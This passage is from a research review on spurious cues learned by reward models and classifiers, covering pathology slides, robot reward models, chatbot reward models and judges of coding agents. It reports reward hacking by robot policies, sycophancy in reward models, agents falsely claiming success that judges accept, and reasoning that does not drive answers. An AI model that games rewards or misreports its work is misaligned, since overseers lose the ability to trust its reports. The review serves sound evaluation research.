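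The tissue around a tumour can also be a local cue. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used relevance propagation to find the areas that a model had treated as the best evidence of HPV, then counted the types of cell there. In one group of slides, all from the tonsils, many of the cells were immune cells outside the tumour. This pattern would have been less clear from the map or the cell counts alone. HPV-related cancers are common in the tonsils, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection. The researchers raise this only as a possibility, and confirming it would require slides of HPV-negative tonsil tumours.

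### Cues spread over the whole slide

Hospital signatures are much harder to see on a map, because a hospital's stain affects every tile. Suppose that the stain adds the same amount d to every tile's value. The score becomes

Σₖ aₖ (vₖ + d) = Σₖ aₖ vₖ + d

because the weights sum to 1. If d is 0.5, the score in the three-tile example rises from 0.21 to 0.71. It would rise by 0.5 with any other set of weights too. The weights themselves may not change at all. If the stain raises every tile's raw attention score by the same amount, the softmax formula gives exactly the same weights as before. The attention map of a slide whose prediction depends on the hospital could therefore be identical to that of a slide whose prediction doesn't.

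The better methods don't solve this problem. Single-tile perturbation would add 0.5 to every tile's score, which leaves their order unchanged. Relevance propagation would divide the 0.5 among the tiles in proportion to their attention weights, so if attention was highest on the tumour, most of the hospital's effect would appear there. Removing tiles doesn't help, since every remaining tile still has the stain. A map could even score perfectly in the removal test without showing that the hospital had influenced the prediction.

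Researchers can find this kind of cue only by changing it across the whole slide or by comparing slides from different hospitals, as Howard and colleagues did when they kept each hospital's slides together in either the training set or the test set. The same arithmetic would apply to a reward model that pooled video frames by attention if a laboratory's lighting affected every frame equally, although that is an inference from the formula.

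### Cues that are absent

A model can also base a positive prediction on something missing from the slide. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square, like a pathologist's pen mark, to every healthy slide in CAMELYON16 and left the cancerous slides unchanged. A model trained on these slides classified the test set perfectly.

The model had learned that a slide without a blue square is positive, much like the models in Raff and Holt's bait test. When the researchers deleted the tumours, it still classified every slide as cancerous. Yet on a cancerous slide, its attention map strongly highlighted the tumour, so anyone checking the map would have concluded that the model had learned to detect cancer.

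The tumour could still stand out because the slide's score is a weighted average. If the classifier gives every tissue tile the same value, a slide without blue tiles gets that value as its score, however the model distributes its attention. The weights must still sum to 1, so some tiles will usually look brighter than others, and tumour tiles may stand out simply because their features are unusual.

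A search for the most influential tiles indicated more clearly that something was wrong. On one cancerous slide, no tile changed the prediction by more than 0.02, and the small effects were spread evenly over the tissue. In a model trained without the blue squares, the largest effect was 0.09 and the influential tiles were inside the tumour. An evenly spread effect is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the missing object, since it could also mean that the model relied on the stain.

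Attention maps of healthy slides might have revealed the blue square, because those slides contained it and the model used it as evidence against cancer. Checking maps from both classes is therefore safer than checking only those from positive slides. Adding the square to a cancerous slide would directly test whether the model relies on it, but only someone who already suspected the square would think to do this.

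### Cues in the same place as the disease

The shortcut and the true signal may also share the same tiles. If a pathologist had drawn over each tumour in ink, a map that highlighted those tiles would not show whether the model used the ink, the cancer cells or both. The same problem arises with BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability, which often occur in the same tumour. An additive model could assign the right contribution to each tile and still not show which property of the tissue accounts for it.

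Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, try to identify the property by editing images of the tissue. They trained a network called a sparse autoencoder on 141 million tiles to break each tile's features into recurring visual patterns, such as gland formation. To explain a prediction, they choose a pattern associated with another class and strengthen it in some of the slide's tiles. An image generator draws the altered tissue, and the original model classifies the result. If the prediction changes, comparing the original and altered images suggests what the model responds to.

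They use attention to decide which tiles to edit. In all nine types of change they tested, editing the tiles with high attention shifted the prediction at least as much as editing the same number of random tiles. Attention therefore gives useful information about where an edit will matter, but it doesn't show what to edit.

Editing about 6% of the tiles was enough to turn a prediction of normal colon tissue into a confident prediction of cancer, but changing a head and neck tumour's prediction from HPV-negative to HPV-positive required editing half the tiles. Choosing tiles by attention helped most in changes like this one, where the tissue associated with the new class was sparse.

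Six pathologists who didn't know which method had produced each image judged SCALE's edits more plausible than those from other methods in 91.7% of comparisons. But a plausible image may still differ from the original in unintended ways. If strengthening one pattern also changes the colour of the tissue, a model that relies on colour will respond, and it will seem to rely on the pattern. The nine changes all involved features of disease, such as tumour growth and HPV status, so they didn't test whether the method could separate a planted cue from a tumour in the same tiles.

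## Do reward models for robots and games learn spurious cues from trajectory labels?

In several experiments, reward models for simulated robots and small games learned spurious cues from labels on whole trajectories. It is much less clear that this happened because the labels were coarse. We found no study that compares trajectory labels with step labels using the same reward model and the same recordings, and gaps in the recordings often explain the failure at least as well.

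### Accurate reward models, failing robots

Tien and colleagues studied three simulated tasks in detail. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot uses a spoon to bring food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, they took a policy that already worked well and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. Because all the pairs came from the same 324 episodes, they contain less information than 52,326 independent comparisons would. They then trained a small neural network to predict reward from these comparisons, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

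| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also fail because the training algorithm didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. Tien and colleagues checked for this by using the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the other policy scored 124 despite performing the task much better. The failing policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so poor optimisation can't explain the failures.

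This check can also give the opposite result. In Half Cheetah, a running task, the reward model gave the good policy 816 points and the policy trained on it only 191, so the optimisation had failed. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

### A spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the reward model learned the wrong formula from a relevant input. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters along a line through the head, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of it and positive values behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth, so along this line it behaves like −|d|. In front of the mouth, −|d| and d are equal, so at 10 cm both are −10. At 10 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is still −10 but d is +10.

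In most of the recordings, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward d. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, even behind the head.

Tien and colleagues diagnosed this with gradient saliency maps, which show how much a slight increase in each input would change the predicted reward at each step. The gradient for d stayed positive throughout, but in a correct model it would turn negative once the spoon had passed the mouth.

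The map for Reacher showed a slight positive gradient for the arm's angular velocity, which has no direct effect on the true reward. Fast movement was slightly more common in high-reward states in the training data. A small error like this can dominate the model's score when a policy exploits it. If the model adds 0.01 points per unit of speed, it adds 0.05 points at a speed of 5 and 5 points at a speed of 500. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast. In the test data, the model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored the folded, spinning arm above both.

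These maps were fairly easy to read because the inputs were at most a few dozen named quantities and the researchers knew the true reward.

### Distractors, noise and hidden information

Tien and colleagues next varied the inputs and the labels. Distractors are inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles. Removing them from Reacher greatly improved the trained policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. The reward model's test accuracy improved only slightly, so checking it would have revealed little of the problem. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input, the spoon's position.

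They also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One was less reliable when two trajectories were close in quality, one gave more weight to later steps, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. The first judge mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, yet collecting more of its labels seemed to make the policies worse.

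In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on states from the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on states that the new policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). The differences are small, but they may help explain why the worse reward model can score better in a test on familiar data.

Hiding relevant information hurt performance the most. When the Feeding reward model couldn't observe the food, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The 97% is also far above the 60% in the main experiment, so trajectory labels can evidently work well for Feeding under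 the right conditions.

In the Itch Scratching task, a robot must touch the right spot, move between contacts and limit its force. The reward model received information about all three, but more data, a larger network, clean labels and the removal of distractors did not produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that showed whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

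### Coarse labels or narrow data?

Step labels might have prevented some of these failures, but the study did not include them. They look most promising for Itch Scratching, where they would mark when the robot scratched. They could also have helped in Reacher, where moments with the same distance and motor commands would get the same label regardless of speed.

The case for step labels is weaker in Feeding. If the spoon is in front of the mouth at every recorded step, d fits the step labels just as well as −|d|, just as step labels couldn't distinguish the cup from the lamp on the gripper. The recordings seem to have included a few states behind the mouth, and step labels would have made those states more useful. Recording more of them would address the problem more directly.

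Narrow data may not be the whole explanation either. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they sampled 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Afterward, the reward model still had a low test error and the policy still performed poorly. The 500 new trajectories should have helped if missing data were the only problem, although each round involved only brief training.

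They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to measure how far it had moved away. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy exploited that network's errors too.

### Ripples in a glass of water

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid games with known spurious cues. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded agents walk to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. The other games use position or colour as the spurious cue. For example, the door the agent must reach is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall at test.

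Their remedy, IMPEC, changes which recordings people compare. It works as follows:

1. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which represents many plausible reward functions instead of one.
2. The algorithm picks the recording whose rank would do most to narrow down these functions.
3. A person compares it with recordings that are already in order until its place is clear.
4. The algorithm then infers how it compares with every other recording in the list.

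If 64 recordings are already in order, with no ties, placing another takes about six questions and yields 64 comparisons.

In a game with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 8.7 with standard preference learning and 17.7 with IMPEC, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. With the standard method, some runs learned the goal and others learned the cue, as expected when the labels fit both rules. The gain was small in a game about fetching keys (10.6 to 11.5), and every method did badly in the door game. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

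IMPEC still uses labels on whole recordings, so its gains came from choosing better comparisons. It can't help if the cue and the goal always occur together in the recordings.

### Planted colours

Robot experiments with a planted cue give clearer results. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the right trajectory. These are the results for models that learned one task each from images:

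| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% |

The 17% in Pick is exactly 100% minus 83%, which suggests that the model chose by colour alone. Models given numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images were more accurate, at 54% to 99% after the swap.

Step labels would probably not have helped much, because the larger cube has the same colour in every frame. More varied data helped, even though the labels were no finer. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, and the accuracy of a single model trained on all four ranged from 53% to 87% after the swap.

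Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits a model's representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the matching part to account for the preference. With all four tasks, accuracy after the swap rose to at least 96%. Each reason applies to the whole trajectory, so in this case the model needed to learn why one trajectory was better but not which steps made it better.

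The same weakness appeared with backgrounds. In a pushing task, the preferred trajectories had a blue background and the others a grey one. When the backgrounds were swapped, the ordinary reward model had 23% accuracy. Adding reasons for the preferences raised this to 79%, but all the reasons were simulated, and real people might give vaguer or less reliable ones.

### Full trajectories or short segments?

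Developers can also make labels finer by asking people to compare short segments, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses full trajectories instead. Its method starts with a human-written reward function and learns a correction from preferences. In one of the paper's simulations, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin, each trajectory has 5,760 steps.

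The researchers acknowledge that full trajectories make credit assignment harder. They suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results, but they did not test this by training on segments. Their method still matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, which suggests that coarse labels can be enough to correct a reward function that is already partly right.

They favored full trajectories because their preference labels came from a simulated judge, which adds up the true rewards in each trajectory and picks the larger total. Earlier research had found that people don't judge short segments this way. Suppose a robot earns a point only when it delivers a parcel. In one segment it carries the parcel almost to the door, and in another it wanders off. Both segments earn 0, so the simulated judge scores them equally, but a person would prefer the first. This mismatch largely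 disappears when both trajectories run to the end.

Shorter segments make credit assignment easier but can make simulated labels less realistic. An experiment that only compared shorter and longer segments would not separate these effects.

### Elapsed time and camera angle

Newer reward models take videos of many robots and tasks as input. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them, including general vision-language models, on 1,117 videos of real robots.

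A reward model can learn to treat elapsed time as progress, because a successful robot usually gets closer to its goal as the video goes on. Some developers even use time to label frames automatically, so that frame 30 of 100 counts as 30% progress. Every frame then has its own label, but these finer labels don't prevent the shortcut because they are based only on elapsed time.

A common test measures how closely a model's predicted progress follows elapsed time in successful videos. A control that outputs only elapsed time gets a perfect score of 1. The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward scored 0.81, yet it detected only 4% of the moments when the robot lost progress, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes. It was still among the better models at identifying completed attempts. On videos where the robot lost progress or didn't finish, the outputs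 of nearly two thirds of the models usually followed time more closely than the state of the task.

Recording length may also be a spurious cue. Lee and colleagues created some of RoboReward's examples of partial progress by cutting successful recordings short. This adds much-needed examples of failure, but it could also teach a model that short recordings are worse. None of the studies found for this report tests whether this happens.

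Several papers test how the camera view affects reward models. Almost every model that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested became less accurate when the view hid important evidence, and none could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), filming the same attempts from a second camera changed the rewards from ReWiND, an earlier model, by 18.5% and those from the paper's own model by 3.2%. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduced errors caused by camera changes by giving a reward model information about the camera's geometry. On one task with a changed field of view, the error was about 21% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on images.

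Sensitivity to the camera is a weakness, but these tests don't establish that the camera angle had served as a shortcut in training.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current robot reward models. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from the reward model Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, while those trained on the completion signal did so in 10%.

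Robometer had looked accurate before training. Its AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.85, but for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.54, close to guessing. The overall figure hid this because wrong-drawer attempts made up just 17% of the failures. The rest were easy to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Training made wrong-drawer failures more common because the reward model scored them well above the average attempt. Their mean score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Most other failures scored low, so they became less common, while both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common.

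Luo and colleagues used a counterfactual edit to confirm that the wrong drawer's movement had been producing the reward. After each attempt, they put every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the video again and rescored it. The mean score for wrong-drawer failures fell to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures changed little.

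Robometer also predicts progress during an attempt, but training with a reward for this progress at every step still increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points. This shows that a more detailed reward can contain the same error, though it doesn't isolate the effect of step labels in Robometer's own training.

Luo and colleagues blame the training data and recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three robot reward models overrated unsafe behaviour and attempts that only looked successful. They also blame the training data, which they say contains too few recorded failures. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour brought the scores closer to human judgments.

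Artificial failures may be a poor substitute for real ones. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward partly on successful videos paired with the wrong instructions, which should discourage a model from ignoring the instruction. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer robot on RoboReward's scores, wrong-drawer failures still rose by 11.6 points.

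## Do reward models for language models learn spurious cues from labels on whole answers?

Reward models for chatbots learn spurious cues, including an answer's length and how confident it sounds. Researchers can test for such cues quite easily by rewriting an answer to change one feature and scoring it again. There is much less evidence about the judges that score long runs by coding agents, because few experiments on these judges have isolated a single cue.

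### One preference, four explanations

Suppose a person compares two answers to a factual question. Answer A is long, bulleted, confident and correct, while answer B is short, plain, hesitant and wrong. The person prefers A, and the label records only that preference.

Suppose also that a simple reward model has one weight for each of A's four features and scores an answer by adding up the weights of the features it has. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising any of the four weights increases the probability that A is preferred by the same amount. If the weights all start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally. When A's score reaches 3, each weight is 0.75 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 95%.

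Now suppose the long, bulleted, confident answer is wrong and the short, plain, hesitant one is right. The wrong answer scores 2.25 and the right one 0.75, so the model gives the wrong answer an 82% chance of being preferred.

Other comparisons can separate the features. If two answers differ only in correctness, for example, only the weight on correctness changes. But real datasets still contain correlations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection behind many open reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

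A reward model that favours lists isn't necessarily using a shortcut, because people may have good reasons to prefer a list. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, as an example of a shortcut. If most of the preferred answers in the training data agree with the user, the model can learn to reward agreement, and it will then misjudge cases where the better answer disagrees.

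Labels on each sentence might expose padding, because a redundant sentence would get no credit. They would probably help less with a confident tone, which can run through a whole answer.

### Early evidence on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how much chatbot training could depend on answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

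The reward also rose. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only about 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference for length among the simulated judges can't fully explain these results, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, despite being longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for departing too far from the original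 model kept the extra text descriptive rather than repetitive.

Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Much of its accuracy had apparently come from length. On RLCD, however, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels can't fully explain the length bias there.

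### Which cues still affect scores

Developers now select training data to reduce length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher in that case.

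Hedging also lowers scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than hedged ones, although the hedged ones are less misleading.

To test for sycophancy, they added the user's own suggested answer to the question. They used only questions for which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first when there was no suggestion:

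| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa had ranked all these answers correctly, yet the second column shows that it agreed with a correct user only 60% of the time. Its rankings are evidently unstable when the question changes, so its 63% in the first column is poor evidence of sycophancy. The AllenAI model provides much clearer evidence, because a correct suggestion hardly changed its rankings, while a wrong one led it to prefer the wrong answer more than half the time.

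The reward models also gave higher or lower scores to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations between style and score were weak, about 0.1 on average, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

These experiments don't show whether people favor the same features. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by asking people to judge the edited answers too. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting are less likely to explain the difference in scores. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

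The preference models scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time and the longer one higher 60.1% of the time. Structure was the smaller problem because people mostly preferred structured answers too. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five features, which also included length and sycophancy. The features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36), so the models were not simply reproducing these judges' preferences. However, the people who labelled the training data may have had different preferences.

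Answers can also grow longer when the reward doesn't come from a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a rubric supplied the reward. Criteria that were met by including something in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting for length can make a model rely on sycophancy or expressed confidence instead.

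### How RM-Bench sets style against substance

A benchmark can hide these problems if its better answers come from a stronger language model, because a reward model can then succeed by recognising that model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this in most of its tests by having the same model, GPT-4o, write both answers, with a subtle error in the rejected one. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

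The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine combinations:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
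| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that judged only substance would be equally accurate on easy, normal and hard pairs. A model that always chose the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones, and would have to guess on the normal ones. As in Raff and Holt's bait test, a score below chance means that the model gives more weight to the cue than to the evidence. A leading reward model of 2024 averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard pairs.

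That score is now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful if the three scores are reported separately. A newer model that penalises length could do better on the "hard" pairs than on the "easy" ones, and its average could match that of a model with the opposite bias. How much style changes the length of an answer also varies by subject. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the most elaborate, while correct code answers average 503 and 664.

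### Scoring a solution without its question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, looked for a different weakness: whether reward models for mathematics check that a solution answers the question. They used five datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math. They changed the reward model's input in six ways:

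- They removed the question.
- They removed the first half of the solution's steps.
- They removed the second half.
- They removed all the steps, leaving only the final answer.
- They paired the solution with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

The effect of each change was measured as the absolute difference between the old and new scores over 32 solutions per question. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most. Replacing the numbers changed the scores much more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K.

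They also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. These are the average percentages of correct answers on four of the datasets (all but GaoKao). The Skywork model chose from 16 solutions and the two RLHFlow models from eight:

| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model, 1.5B | RLHFlow outcome model | RLHFlow process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
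| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Different question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. Their most striking evidence is that removing the question had little effect, but a less worrying explanation is that all the candidates answer the same question and a solution often repeats the important facts. If a solution begins "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 8", a teacher could mark it wrong without seeing the question. There was also little gain to lose with the Skywork model, since selecting solutions with the full input raised accuracy by only 2.1 points.

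The other changes suggest that the models do use the question when they have it. When given a different question, both RLHFlow models did slightly worse than no selection, whereas a model that ignored the question would have done as well as before. A good reward model should give every candidate a low score in this test, because none of them answers the question the model received, so its choice among them would be close to random.

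The number test is ambiguous for a similar reason. If Tom has 30 apples in the altered question, a solution that starts from 12 is wrong, so its score should fall. An absolute difference doesn't show whether the score fell or rose. A better test would use solutions that misread one number but are otherwise correct. If their scores were equally high with and without the question, the model would be scoring coherence alone.

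The results also can't be attributed to coarse labels. Three of the four reward models, including a larger Skywork model not in the table, were process reward models, and the fourth was an outcome reward model. The main experiments on score changes used the smaller Skywork model. Xu and colleagues don't describe how the developers obtained the labels, which matters because even a step label can depend on the final outcome. Developers often generate step labels automatically by checking how often solutions continued from a given step reach the right answer.

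The two RLHFlow models allow a rough comparison of outcome and process training. Removing the question lowered the outcome model's score by 3.0 points and the process model's by 1.9. If coarse labels had taught the outcome model to ignore the question, its score would probably have fallen less than the process model's. But this is one pair of models, and the difference is small.

### Judges of coding and tool-using agents

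A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs programs over many steps, so its trajectory can be very long. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes how to train a judge for such trajectories. The judge reads the problem, the trajectory and the final code changes, and learns to output "yes" if the agent solved the problem and "no" otherwise. The reward it assigns is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

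*R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a similar judge and used it to pick one of 26 attempts at each problem. Its choices were correct 42.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a judge trained on only the final code changes, or patch. Since the patch alone determines whether the problem is solved, the paper argues that the first judge relies on other cues, such as the agent's commentary. In one failed run that this judge accepted, its attention was highest on passages where the agent said that it had reproduced the problem and that the fix worked.

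This suggests a shortcut but doesn't establish one. A trajectory also contains legitimate evidence, such as the results of tests the agent ran, and a claim of success is informative if agents usually make it after a test passes. The example is also a single run, and high attention to the claim doesn't prove that it influenced the score. To test this directly, one could delete or reverse the claim, leave the patch and test results unchanged, and score the run again.

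Training on outcomes can make a judge model less likely to accept failed runs. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) started with a general language model that accepted almost every run, identifying only 51 of 14,704 failures. They first trained it on explanations that a stronger model had written by comparing successful and failed runs. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the judge's verdict matched the software test result and −1 otherwise. The final judge identified 64% of the failed runs, and overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

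About two thirds of the runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have scored 66%. On the R2E-Gym tasks, accepting every run would have scored 68%, but the trained judge scored only 62%. Hu and Chong kept the test problems separate from the training problems, but the same agent produced all the runs. If that agent's successful runs tended to share a feature, such as a particular kind of closing message, the judge could use it in both sets. Testing on another agent's runs would help check for this, just as testing on data from a held-out hospital helps check for cues specific to the training hospitals.

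There is more evidence that judges accept false claims when they are general language models following a prompt. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested 12 such judges on web agents' runs against experts' verdicts. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it marked successful had failed. In one case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that some multimodal judges flagged only half of the failures. Nobody had trained these judges on outcomes for such runs, so their mistakes aren't evidence that training on whole-trajectory labels causes this shortcut.

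Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, compared prompted judges with reward models on pairs of tool-use trajectories. They describe judges that favoured unnecessary tool calls, rewarded an agent for repeating a call that had just failed, and approved a completed plan after the user had changed the request. They don't report how often each error occurred. Several judges were less accurate than chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, but this doesn't show that they rewarded length. The researchers had kept the two trajectories in each pair similar in length, so a judge could gain little by choosing the longer one.

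Agents don't always learn to claim success without testing their work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) searched the first 40 turns of coding agents' training runs for claims of success made without running any program. Such claims occurred in only 0.4–0.6% of runs, whether the reward came from tests or from a rubric. The search would have missed an agent that ran an irrelevant program and then claimed success.

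### When the reward is correct but the reasoning is unused

A policy can also take a shortcut when the reward contains no mistake. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write out their reasoning before answering. A fixed rule, rather than a learned reward model, scored the final answer. The researchers then tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

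Their first measure cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens of reasoning. The measure is

causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ D(pₖ, p_T)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and stays at 90% throughout, the causal importance is 0.

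The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 40 kinds of puzzle generally became more accurate, but the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The model had apparently learned to solve those puzzles without relying on its written reasoning.

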